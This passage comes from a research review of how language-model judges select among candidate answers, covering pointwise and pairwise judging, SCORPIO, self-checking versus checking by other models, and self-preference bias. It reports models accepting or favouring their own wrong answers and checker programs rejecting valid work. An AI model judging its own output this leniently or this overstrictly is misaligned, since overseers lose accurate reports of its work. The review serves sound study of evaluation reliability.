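Choosing patches by pointwise judging resolved only six more issues on SWE-bench Lite than taking the first patch. One likely reason is score saturation, in which the judge gives most candidates the highest score, so the scores don't distinguish between them.

The problem of matching elements to groups by divisibility, described earlier, shows how little information saturated scores contain. Four of the sixteen programs were correct, so a random choice among them would be right 25% of the time. Twelve programs received a 10, and only three of those were correct, so a random choice among the top scorers would also be right 25% of the time. The sixteen judging calls had not improved the odds. Each of the three correct programs with a 10 tied with nine incorrect ones, and the fourth, which scored 3, scored below the same nine. Counting ties as errors, the ranking error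 was at least 75%, or 36 of the 48 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program.

Pointwise judging, in which the judge sees each program alone, returned a program that was slow because it checked every element against every group. The judge could easily miss this fault because the program gave the right answers on small examples, the only ones a judge can trace by hand. A correct program found the divisors of each group's size and looked them up in a table. The slow program's nested loops were much easier to notice when the judge saw the two programs side by side.

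On another problem, fourteen of the sixteen programs were correct and fifteen received a 10. A random choice among those fifteen would almost always have picked a correct program, but the script took the first in the list, which was wrong because it checked the last character inside a stretch of text instead of the first character after it. Pairwise judging ranked the two faulty programs last.

Pointwise scores can also be wrong without being saturated. In a third case, the only correct program received an 8 and a faulty one received a 10. Better tie-breaking would not have helped, but pairwise judging ranked the correct program first.

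Finer scores are another way to reduce ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible scores, instead of the single number it prints. If the judge would print 10 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3, the candidate's score is 9.7. A tournament uses these scores, first arranging the candidates in a random ring and comparing neighbours. Each candidate appears once as solution A and once as solution B, which cancels any preference for one position. Each remaining candidate is then compared only with those that did best in the ring. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, this tournament was more accurate than V1 with a similar number of comparisons.

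### Random groups of four

Buvanesh and colleagues asked whether a tournament is necessary. Their method, SCORPIO, uses random groups of four instead. It can rate each of 128 candidates once in 32 calls, while pointwise judging needs 128.

The SCORPIO experiments used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B on HMMT mathematics, Reasoning Gym puzzle games and LiveCodeBench v6. Each model wrote 128 candidates per problem and judged them itself. All methods had the same budget, and the pointwise judge scored each candidate repeatedly, which makes it a stronger baseline than a single score. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the better of V1 and pointwise judging. On code, all three methods reached similar peak accuracy. SCORPIO also beat the pivot tournament by 8 points on HMMT, but the two did about equally well on code.

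Judging candidates in groups of four is a compromise. Judging them one at a time gave the highest bias, which fits the idea that a judge notices a faulty assumption more easily when another solution avoids it. Larger groups also give each candidate more ratings for the same money, so the variance falls faster. But on code, groups of eight had higher bias than smaller groups, possibly because the judge had too many programs to follow at once.

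Even with SCORPIO, the models often failed to pick a correct answer that they had written. Averaged over the two models and three benchmarks, accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below pass@128. Such losses are more common in larger pools. With V1 and GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, the gap between accuracy and pass@N grew from about 5 points with 8 candidates to 11 with 128. An added candidate may be the first correct answer in the pool, but it may also be a wrong answer that the judge overrates.

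A single wrong candidate that the judge overrates can make its selection wrong without raising the ranking error much. Suppose 64 of 128 candidates are correct, and the judge orders every pair properly except that it always puts the same wrong candidate first. It then misranks only 64 of the 4,096 correct–incorrect pairs, or 1.6%, but selects a wrong answer every time.

Buvanesh and colleagues ranked each pool twenty times to find out how much of the error extra judging could remove, counting how often each pair of correct and incorrect answers came out in the wrong order. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, the variance part of the ranking error fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the error. The variance closely followed the curve a + b/√M, where M is the number of rounds. By extending that curve and holding the bias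 at its last measured value, they estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the number of rounds grows.

Bias fell during the first few rounds because averaging corrected the order of pairs where the correct candidate's expected score was only slightly higher. The remaining bias comes from pairs where the wrong candidate has the higher expected score.

More capable models also leave correct attempts unselected. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 score higher on Terminal-Bench 4 with five attempts than with one, but this gain shows how much a perfect judge could add, not how much the models' own judgement would. Buvanesh and colleagues measured the effect of a model's own judgement using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Gemini made eight attempts at each task and used SCORPIO to compare summaries of them. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8,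 and again the variance kept falling while the bias did not.

A model can also rank its answers before they are complete. In one experiment, the model paused after every 2,048 tokens, estimated which unfinished solutions were likely to succeed, and dropped the lowest-rated quarter. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, this method was 10 points more accurate than the best competing search method. On the mathematics problems of AIME 2024, it did about as well as a method that scores unfinished solutions by the model's token probabilities and so needs no judging calls.

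SCORPIO also helped with Recursive Self-Aggregation, which repeatedly merges a model's answers into new ones. Without ranking, accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 fell by 6 points when the pool of candidate answers grew from 8 to 128. On one problem, a few candidates tried to call unavailable software tools, and the model copied this mistake when it merged answers. The share of candidates with the mistake rose from 5.8% to 40% over ten rounds. When SCORPIO kept only the better half of the pool after each round, these candidates almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

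### Matched or random opponents

Singh and colleagues disagree with Buvanesh and colleagues about which candidates a judge should compare. V1's Swiss phase pairs candidates that have similar scores. With GPT-OSS-20B, sixteen candidates and 48 comparisons, this pairing reached 76.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 72.5% for random pairing. Singh and colleagues conclude that comparing closely matched candidates gives more informative judgements.

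Buvanesh and colleagues compared V1, which uses matched pairing, with a version of SCORPIO that shows the judge random pairs instead of groups of four. They used the same model for both methods and tested them on LiveCodeBench v6 and HMMT. Random pairing reduced variance faster on both benchmarks, and its ranking error was similar or lower with larger budgets. Matched pairing had less bias on LiveCodeBench but more on HMMT.

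The argument for comparing candidates with similar scores comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which each player has a fixed strength and the stronger player wins more often. When two players are nearly equal, the result is hard to predict, so observing it is informative. But a language model's verdict on two similar candidates may be less consistent from one call to the next, which is how Buvanesh and colleagues explain V1's higher variance. And if two programs have similar scores because both are correct, comparing them cannot help separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

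The experiments also differ enough that it is hard to tell whether their results contradict each other. Singh and colleagues found an advantage of five problems out of 131 using pools of 16 candidates, while Buvanesh and colleagues used pools of 128. Accuracy depends only on which candidate comes first, while ranking error depends on the order of every correct–incorrect pair, so a method can do better on one and worse on the other. SCORPIO also averages ratings, whereas V1 computes weighted win rates, which may explain part of the difference. The results give little reason to prefer a tournament for mathematics. For code they are mixed, and V1 and SCORPIO reached similar accuracy with a large pool and enough judging.

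### When correct candidates are scarce

A judge would be most valuable on problems that the model rarely solves, because a majority vote almost always fails there. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the judge is also least reliable on these problems. In their main test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged its own answers. It wrote at least 16 answers to each of 15,336 questions from four reasoning benchmarks, and up to 128 when correct or incorrect answers were in short supply. In separate calls, it then ranked these answers eight at a time, seeing the reasoning behind each one but not the selected option.

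On the questions with the smallest share of correct answers, the judge ranked correct answers above incorrect ones less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Its rankings improved steeply as correct answers became more common. A curve fitted to the results reached half of its improvement over chance when 14.7% of the model's answers to a question were correct.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the pattern arises simply because a judge does better when it sees more correct answers side by side. They gave the judge exactly two correct and six incorrect answers to each question, and the curve hardly changed, with its halfway point at 12.2%. So the number of correct answers in the prompt does not explain the pattern. When a model seldom solves a question, its correct and incorrect reasoning also seem harder to tell apart. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions,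 the halfway point was higher, at 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones.

These findings matter when the verifier gain formula is applied to hard and easy problems with the same judge error rates. If the judge gets worse as the model's accuracy falls, the formula will overestimate the gain on the hardest problems. Singh and colleagues found large gains on "hard" programming problems, which is consistent with this because the model still solved 40.2% of them at the first attempt.

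The pattern does not depend on a model judging its own answers, since it remained when another model, Mimo v2.5, ranked DeepSeek's. But it nearly vanished when DeepSeek ranked answers that Mimo had written with its optional reasoning switched off, so the halfway point for one model's answers may not apply to another's.

Ji and colleagues then compared the judge's first choice with a majority vote over the same eight answers:

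| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Judge's first choice compared with majority vote |
|---|---|
| Above 0% but below 12.5% | 6.0 points higher |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 7.9 points higher |
| Above 62.5% but below 100% | 3.2 points lower |

The judge beats the vote in the first row, even though that row includes the questions where the judge's rankings were worse than chance. A vote hardly ever picks a correct answer that appears once among eight, so the judge can do better by finding it only occasionally. When most answers are correct, the vote is already reliable, and the judge sometimes picks a wrong answer instead.

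Combining majority vote with the judge's ranking worked best. Over 81,390 pools of eight answers, majority vote was right 63.8% of the time, the judge's first choice 69.0%, and rules that combined the two between 70.8% and 71.0%. In these rules, every answer votes, but those that the judge ranks higher get more weight. One version gives weights of 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1 from first place to last. If three correct answers are in first, second and fourth place, their total weight is 138, while five copies of the same wrong answer in the other places have a total of 66, so the correct answer wins although it is outnumbered.

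The judge's advantage over the vote also depended on the number of candidates. When DeepSeek was both author and judge, the judge was 13.5 points more accurate than the vote with two candidates, where a vote can only pick at random if the answers differ. With sixteen candidates, the two methods were about equally accurate, because the additional samples gave the correct answer enough votes to win on many questions.

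Discussion among copies of the model was much less effective at recovering a correct answer that only a minority of copies had given. Ji and colleagues had five copies of DeepSeek answer 2,450 medical questions, read each other's arguments and revise their answers, after which a final judge chose one. This committee was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 41.1% for a majority vote without discussion, but used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one copy had the right one, the committee returned that wrong answer 73% of the time.

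## Experiments comparing self-checking with checking by another model

In most of the experiments so far, each model judged its own answers. These experiments show how many correct answers a model overlooks, but not whether another model would have chosen better. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models and three kinds of checker: the model that wrote the answer, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family. On average, the model that wrote the answer was the least useful checker.

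### The main comparison

The models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. Some are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The comparison of the three kinds of checker uses the 21 post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The nine benchmarks cover mathematics, everyday and academic knowledge, and three kinds of generated puzzle.

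The prompt describes the checker as a teacher and the answer as a student's, so it doesn't tell a model when the answer is its own. Any leniency the model shows towards its own answers must therefore be a response to their text.

Lu and colleagues measured how useful a verifier was by verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers it accepted. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, a little larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than less accurate ones did. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or their family had written, but a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families.

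A checker can have high overall accuracy even if it never detects a wrong answer. For example, a model that solves 95% of problems and accepts every answer it writes judges 95% of its answers correctly but catches none of its errors.

Post-training had a similar effect. It raised the average solving accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. Both families then rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. They gained less from self-checking but became better at checking other families' answers.

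### Whose mistakes are easier to catch

Part of the difference in gain would appear even if a model judged every author equally well, because a checker with the same error rates produces a smaller gain when the author is usually right. A strong model's own answers are usually right, so checking them leaves less room for improvement than checking answers from other families, which include many weaker models.

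Weaker models may also make more obvious mistakes. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to olympiad problems, and mathematicians labelled each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. The three models then checked the steps. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest solver. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of either other model, as the results of Lu and colleagues would predict. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions rather than its own, and Claude marked almost every step correct, whichever model wrote it.

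Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated the effect of authorship from these other differences. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then each checked the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for some checkers being more lenient overall and some models making more convincing mistakes. All six checkers were still more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A checker that would accept another model's comparable mistake half of the time would accept its own 70% to 90% of the time.

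A likely reason is that the model makes the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers, the new answer matched the original mistake or was compatible with it 79% of the time. So hiding the answer from the checker does not make the check independent. In a loop that used the checker's verdicts as feedback for five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted.

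Narrower questions worked better. In one test, the model compared its answer with an alternative and named the smallest visible difference that would decide between them. A new call, which included neither answer, then checked the image for that feature. This withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

### Similar solutions

If shared mistakes are the problem, a checker should also do worse on the work of other models that solve problems the way it does. Lu and colleagues tested this with twelve post-trained models. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an "embedding") and measured how close two models' solutions to the same problem were. They averaged this over all the problems to get a similarity score for each of 24 pairs of models within families and 108 across families.

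The more similar the two models were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Across families, the gain also fell clearly as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a strong trend. A second measure of similarity, the probability the checker assigns to the author's text, gave the same result across families. Within families, the checker also accepted more wrong answers as similarity on this measure rose, but the gain increased slightly.

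Similarity may partly be a proxy for accuracy here. Strong models resemble each other because they reach the same correct answers, and there is less to gain from checking answers that are mostly correct. This explains the increase in false positives less well, since false positives involve only wrong answers.

The result is useful because a model's family name is a poor guide to how independent it is of other models. The four DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its much larger R1. They count as a different family from Qwen2.5 even though they share much of its early training.

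### Checking while solving

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong reasoning models gain so little from checking themselves. These models already check their work while solving, so few errors are left for a separate check to find. To test this explanation, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The two older families also gained more from self-checking.

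This is weak evidence, because a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake. The results for Qwen2.5 also count against the explanation, because post-training reduced its gain from self-checking too, although the post-trained models hardly ever use these phrases. Something else must have lowered their gain.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what such checks achieve, using 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and several DeepSeek models. Another model marked every point where a solution reached an answer, and the researchers compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the time, the model confirmed the answer it already had. In most cases, fewer than 2% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy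 by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These checks correct so little that they can hardly have already provided the benefit of a separate check. A model that has settled on a wrong answer seems to confirm it whether it rechecks in the same response or in a new call. However, the study counts only checks made after a complete answer. A model might also catch a mistake partway through a calculation, which would improve its first answer but not be counted as a check.

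Another experiment in *First Try Matters* suggests that text with repeated checks is useful mainly as training material. The researchers trained two small models on solutions that stopped at either the first or the sixth answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longer solutions were 4.05 points more accurate on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

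### Why the task matters

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A completed Sudoku grid is right if every row, column and box contains each digit once, and a checker can confirm this without solving the puzzle. Likewise, solving 3SAT, a logic problem, means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short conditions, but a checker only has to fill in the values and read through the conditions.

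Lu and colleagues found larger gains on these two puzzles, and on the mathematics sets GSM8K and AIME, than on the other benchmarks. Checking a matrix product usually means redoing the multiplication, and checking an answer about social science takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. Self-checking gained little on any of the tasks, so easy checking helped mostly when another model did it. The puzzles were also small. The Sudoku grids had twelve empty cells, and the logic problems had at most eight variables, or 256 possible combinations of values.

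Language models can struggle to check answers even when checking is easy in principle. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems, including multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Pandit and colleagues found the opposite for olympiad solutions, where models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly. But this is a low bar, because a model that writes 60% of its steps correctly and calls every step correct will also judge 60% of them correctly, without detecting any errors.

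### Recognising facts

The claim that checking takes the same knowledge as answering is only partly right for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it. After training moved on to unrelated facts, they could also still recognise it for longer than they could state it.

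Commercial models show the same pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues tested them on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the correct score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. A model that has only partly learned a fact may therefore be able to check it.

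The incorrect scores in this test were random changes to the real ones, whereas a model checking its own answer has to reject a mistake that it found plausible. This matters because, in another of their tests, models were worse at rejecting a false claim about a song's chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later than if the song was picked at random from the top ten. In the experiments with invented facts, models that had learned a new answer to replace an old one often accepted both.

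More reasoning did not reliably help. The table shows how the models' judgements changed when the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, averaged over the share values, basketball scores and lottery numbers:

| Model | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49% → 69% | 29% → 17% |
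| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% |

With more reasoning, the OpenAI models accepted more true and false statements alike, so their acceptance was hardly more informative. If every statement that GPT-5.4 did not reject counts as accepted, it accepted true statements about 2.3 times as often as false ones at both reasoning settings. The larger Gemini models changed little, and the smallest accepted fewer statements of both kinds. More reasoning made almost no difference to how often any of the models could state the facts themselves.

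A second model did not always catch the errors that the first one missed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. For false basketball scores, the ratio was 2.3, and both models accepted 17% of the false scores.

### Tests on newer models

Lu and colleagues tested open models that are now well behind the best ones. Each test was a single question with a single verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". They also limited outputs to 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer, which may have removed some of the hardest problems for models that reason at length. Tests on more recent models have produced less uniform results.

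*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had models audit solutions to science problems for invalid shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of those by other models, which the paper describes as mild leniency. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, less than the roughly 26% that each flagged in a mixed sample. GPT-5.2 may therefore have flagged fewer of its own solutions partly because they were better, and it still judged them more strictly than the other two models did.

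Whether a second model helps also depends on how good it is. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) studied close votes on mathematics problems, where one more verdict can change the outcome. A verdict from a different model raised accuracy on these problems by 24.2 points, while another sample from the original model added nothing. When the two models swapped roles, accuracy fell by 11.2 points. Each figure rests on fewer than 60 close votes, but the reversal shows that a model is not a good checker just because it is different.

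*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares how well models find 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than a new session of Claude on a measure combining the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 on the tutorials. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had no advantage over Claude.

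One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two different ones. The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage, because it matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors and many of Claude's reviews were in English. Claude had planted the errors on purpose, so the test is weak evidence about mistakes it makes without noticing.

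Self-checking can work better when the model has something to check against. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 long office tasks, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets from a folder of files. Each model made ten attempts at a task, then checked them using the source files and software tools. Choosing among the attempts raised the average score by 4.4 points for Gemini and 4.1 for Claude, compared with a single attempt. When the model also corrected the chosen attempt, the gains rose to 6.2 and 6.4 points. The study did not test whether another model would have checked the attempts better.

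Agreement among the attempts was a poor sign of correctness. On one benchmark, 34% of the values on which all ten of Claude's attempts agreed were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the correct value 74% of the time, but the most common value was correct only 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore use one call to look for evidence that settles disagreements and another to try to disprove what all the attempts agree on. In their example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report, and a third takes the correct amount from the final version. All three give the figure in dollars, and only a search of the source files shows that it should be in euros. A checker with the same files and tools, but without these procedures or the accompanying written guidance on common errors, achieved only about half the gain.

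Tools can also make a checker too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. A system that relied on such a program would often discard correct work and run another attempt.

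## Experiments on whether models favour their own work

Models accept their own mistakes more readily than comparable mistakes by other models. One reason is that a model often repeats its mistake when it checks the answer. It may also favour its own writing, which researchers test by having models compare their own outputs with another author's. Most of the favouritism in early measurements was ordinary misjudgement, but several studies have found some that is harder to explain.

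### Early experiments with summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles, including summaries that the judge itself had written. The judges tended to prefer their own summaries and could recognise them to some extent. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them, which suggested that recognition was causing the preference.

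A model that writes better than other models should prefer its own text. Summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's preference for its own summaries reflects their quality.

### Tasks with known answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using tasks with known answers. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each model then judged its answers against those of the same seven models, which ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie. If it chose different answers when their order was swapped, the comparison counted as a tie.

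The models that solved more problems were also better judges, and they chose their own answers more often. Most of this self-preference was legitimate, meaning that the judge's own answer was correct. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, chose its own answer in 55% of comparisons on MATH500. When it did so and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time.

The results were very different when the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was correct. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of these cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30% and 48%. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often, although this trend was weaker for code.

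The 86% figure is based on few cases. It is the unweighted average of seven rates, one for each rival. The rate was 100% against five rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A weak rival seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of the 100% rates may come from a handful of problems. Across all comparisons with exactly one correct answer, the model chose that answer 92% of the time.

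A strong model also tends to fail on hard problems, where it may misjudge anyone's answer. Suppose a model gets 12 as the answer to a problem when the correct answer is 15. As a judge, it will probably prefer a solution that ends in 12, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues' measure counts that choice as harmful self-preference if the judge wrote the solution, even if authorship didn't affect the choice.

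### Another model's wrong answer as a control

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg and colleagues separate the two explanations by replacing the judge's answer. They take a problem that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then substitute a wrong answer from another model and measure the probability that the judge votes for the replacement, averaging the results if several other models got the problem wrong. The judge has no answer of its own to favour in the second comparison, so the difference between the two probabilities is its excess preference for its own work.

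They applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply wrong, they used other language models to decide which answer was worse. The table shows some of the results:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
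| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

Without the control, Gemma's 42.7% looks like a serious bias, but Gemma was almost as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B did favour its own answers, although this result rests on only 20 wrong answers. (Its 54.1% is not comparable with the earlier 86%, because it averages the judge's vote probabilities instead of counting verdicts.)

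The control reversed the result on news summaries, the task on which Panickssery and colleagues had reported self-preference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. But the summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Although these also lost to the rival's summaries, they may have been better than GPT-4's.

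The same problem affects the whole method, because one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test twice, once using only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's and once using only models of similar overall accuracy. The results were less precise but broadly similar. Excluding replacements from the judge's own model family also made little difference.

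### What the 89.6% figure measures

The paper describes its best-known number, 89.6%, in two ways. The abstract seems to describe it as the share of self-preference covered by the results that stay statistically significant. According to the introduction, evaluator uncertainty "accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference". The detailed results support the introduction's version.

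For each judge and task, dividing the control's rate by the original rate gives the share of the apparent self-preference that remains when another model wrote the answer. The share is 63% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 (34.1 divided by 54.1) and 97% for Gemma 2 27B. It averages 89.6% over 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the four results on news summaries. Including them would raise the average to 93.5%.

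Some of the shares are above 100% because the judge was more likely to vote for the other model's answer than for its own. These results offset those of judges that do favour themselves. Over the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own worse answers 38.8% of the time and for other models' worse answers 34.0% of the time, an average excess of 4.8 percentage points. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. However, Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 10 to 20 points on all three tasks with known answers.

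The 89.6% means that removing favouritism would prevent only a small part of these errors. The judges' choices are no less harmful, since a vote for another model's wrong answer is still a vote for a wrong answer. "Uncertainty" is an interpretation, because a confidently mistaken judge would produce the same result.

### Reasoning before the verdict

The two papers disagree about whether judges favour themselves less when they reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent benefits. Both tested the same five models on MATH500. In the table, the number before each arrow is for an immediate verdict and the number after it is for a verdict with step-by-step reasoning:

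| Judge | Chen and colleagues: own wrong answer preferred | Roytburg and colleagues: votes for own wrong answer | Excess over the control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% → 22.8% | 32.9% → 16.2% | −4.7 → −7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% → 21.2% | 21.4% → 29.4% | −3.8 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 19.3% | 49.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% → 27.0% | 35.7% → 45.9% | −2.8 → 18.4 |
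| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% → 56.2% | 49.1% → 46.6% | 12.4 → 8.3 |

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, and reasoning lowers these rates to 30% and 20%. The judge is now more accurate and votes for its own wrong answers half as often, but it still favours them over other models' wrong answers by 10 points.

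This does not explain why the two papers' uncontrolled rates also moved in opposite directions for two of the judges. One possible cause is that Roytburg and colleagues' two conditions cover different sets of wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, they had 28 wrong answers without reasoning and 122 with it, so the change may be partly due to the different questions.

The results on the other tasks are more favourable to reasoning. The excess fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four of the five on code, so it fell in 11 of 15 comparisons overall. This is also weak evidence because the sets of answers differ, but it is more encouraging than the paper's own summary.

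Chen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek models that write much longer reasoning. On code, the 32-billion-parameter version preferred its own wrong answers 5.4% of the time, compared with 50.2% for Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning. However, each DeepSeek model judged answers it had written, so the answers changed along with the judge. Reasoning probably helps a judge reject more of its own wrong answers, but it is unclear whether reasoning reduces favouritism itself.

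### Answers of similar quality

A judge can also favour its own answer when neither answer is wrong. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by comparing answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 open-ended requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

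Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. A choice counted only if the model made it with the answers shown in both orders. As a control, the model judged pairs of equally good answers by two other authors, with one answer in each pair marked in advance as the target. The bias is the rate at which the model chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose the target.

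Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, choosing its own answer 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2%. Models from the same developer could also differ. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 22.6 points, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 favoured others by 9.7.

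A result near zero does not always mean that the judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and chose the target just as rarely. A judge that always picked the first answer would score zero on both measures.

The results also depend on whether the paired answers were equally good. If the scoring models undervalue short answers, for example, a model that writes and prefers short answers will seem to favour itself. The two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for treating two answers as equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time.

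Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having judges choose between the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. In strongly biased models, this method reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Medical answers with and without names

Another way to control for answer quality is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven judges.

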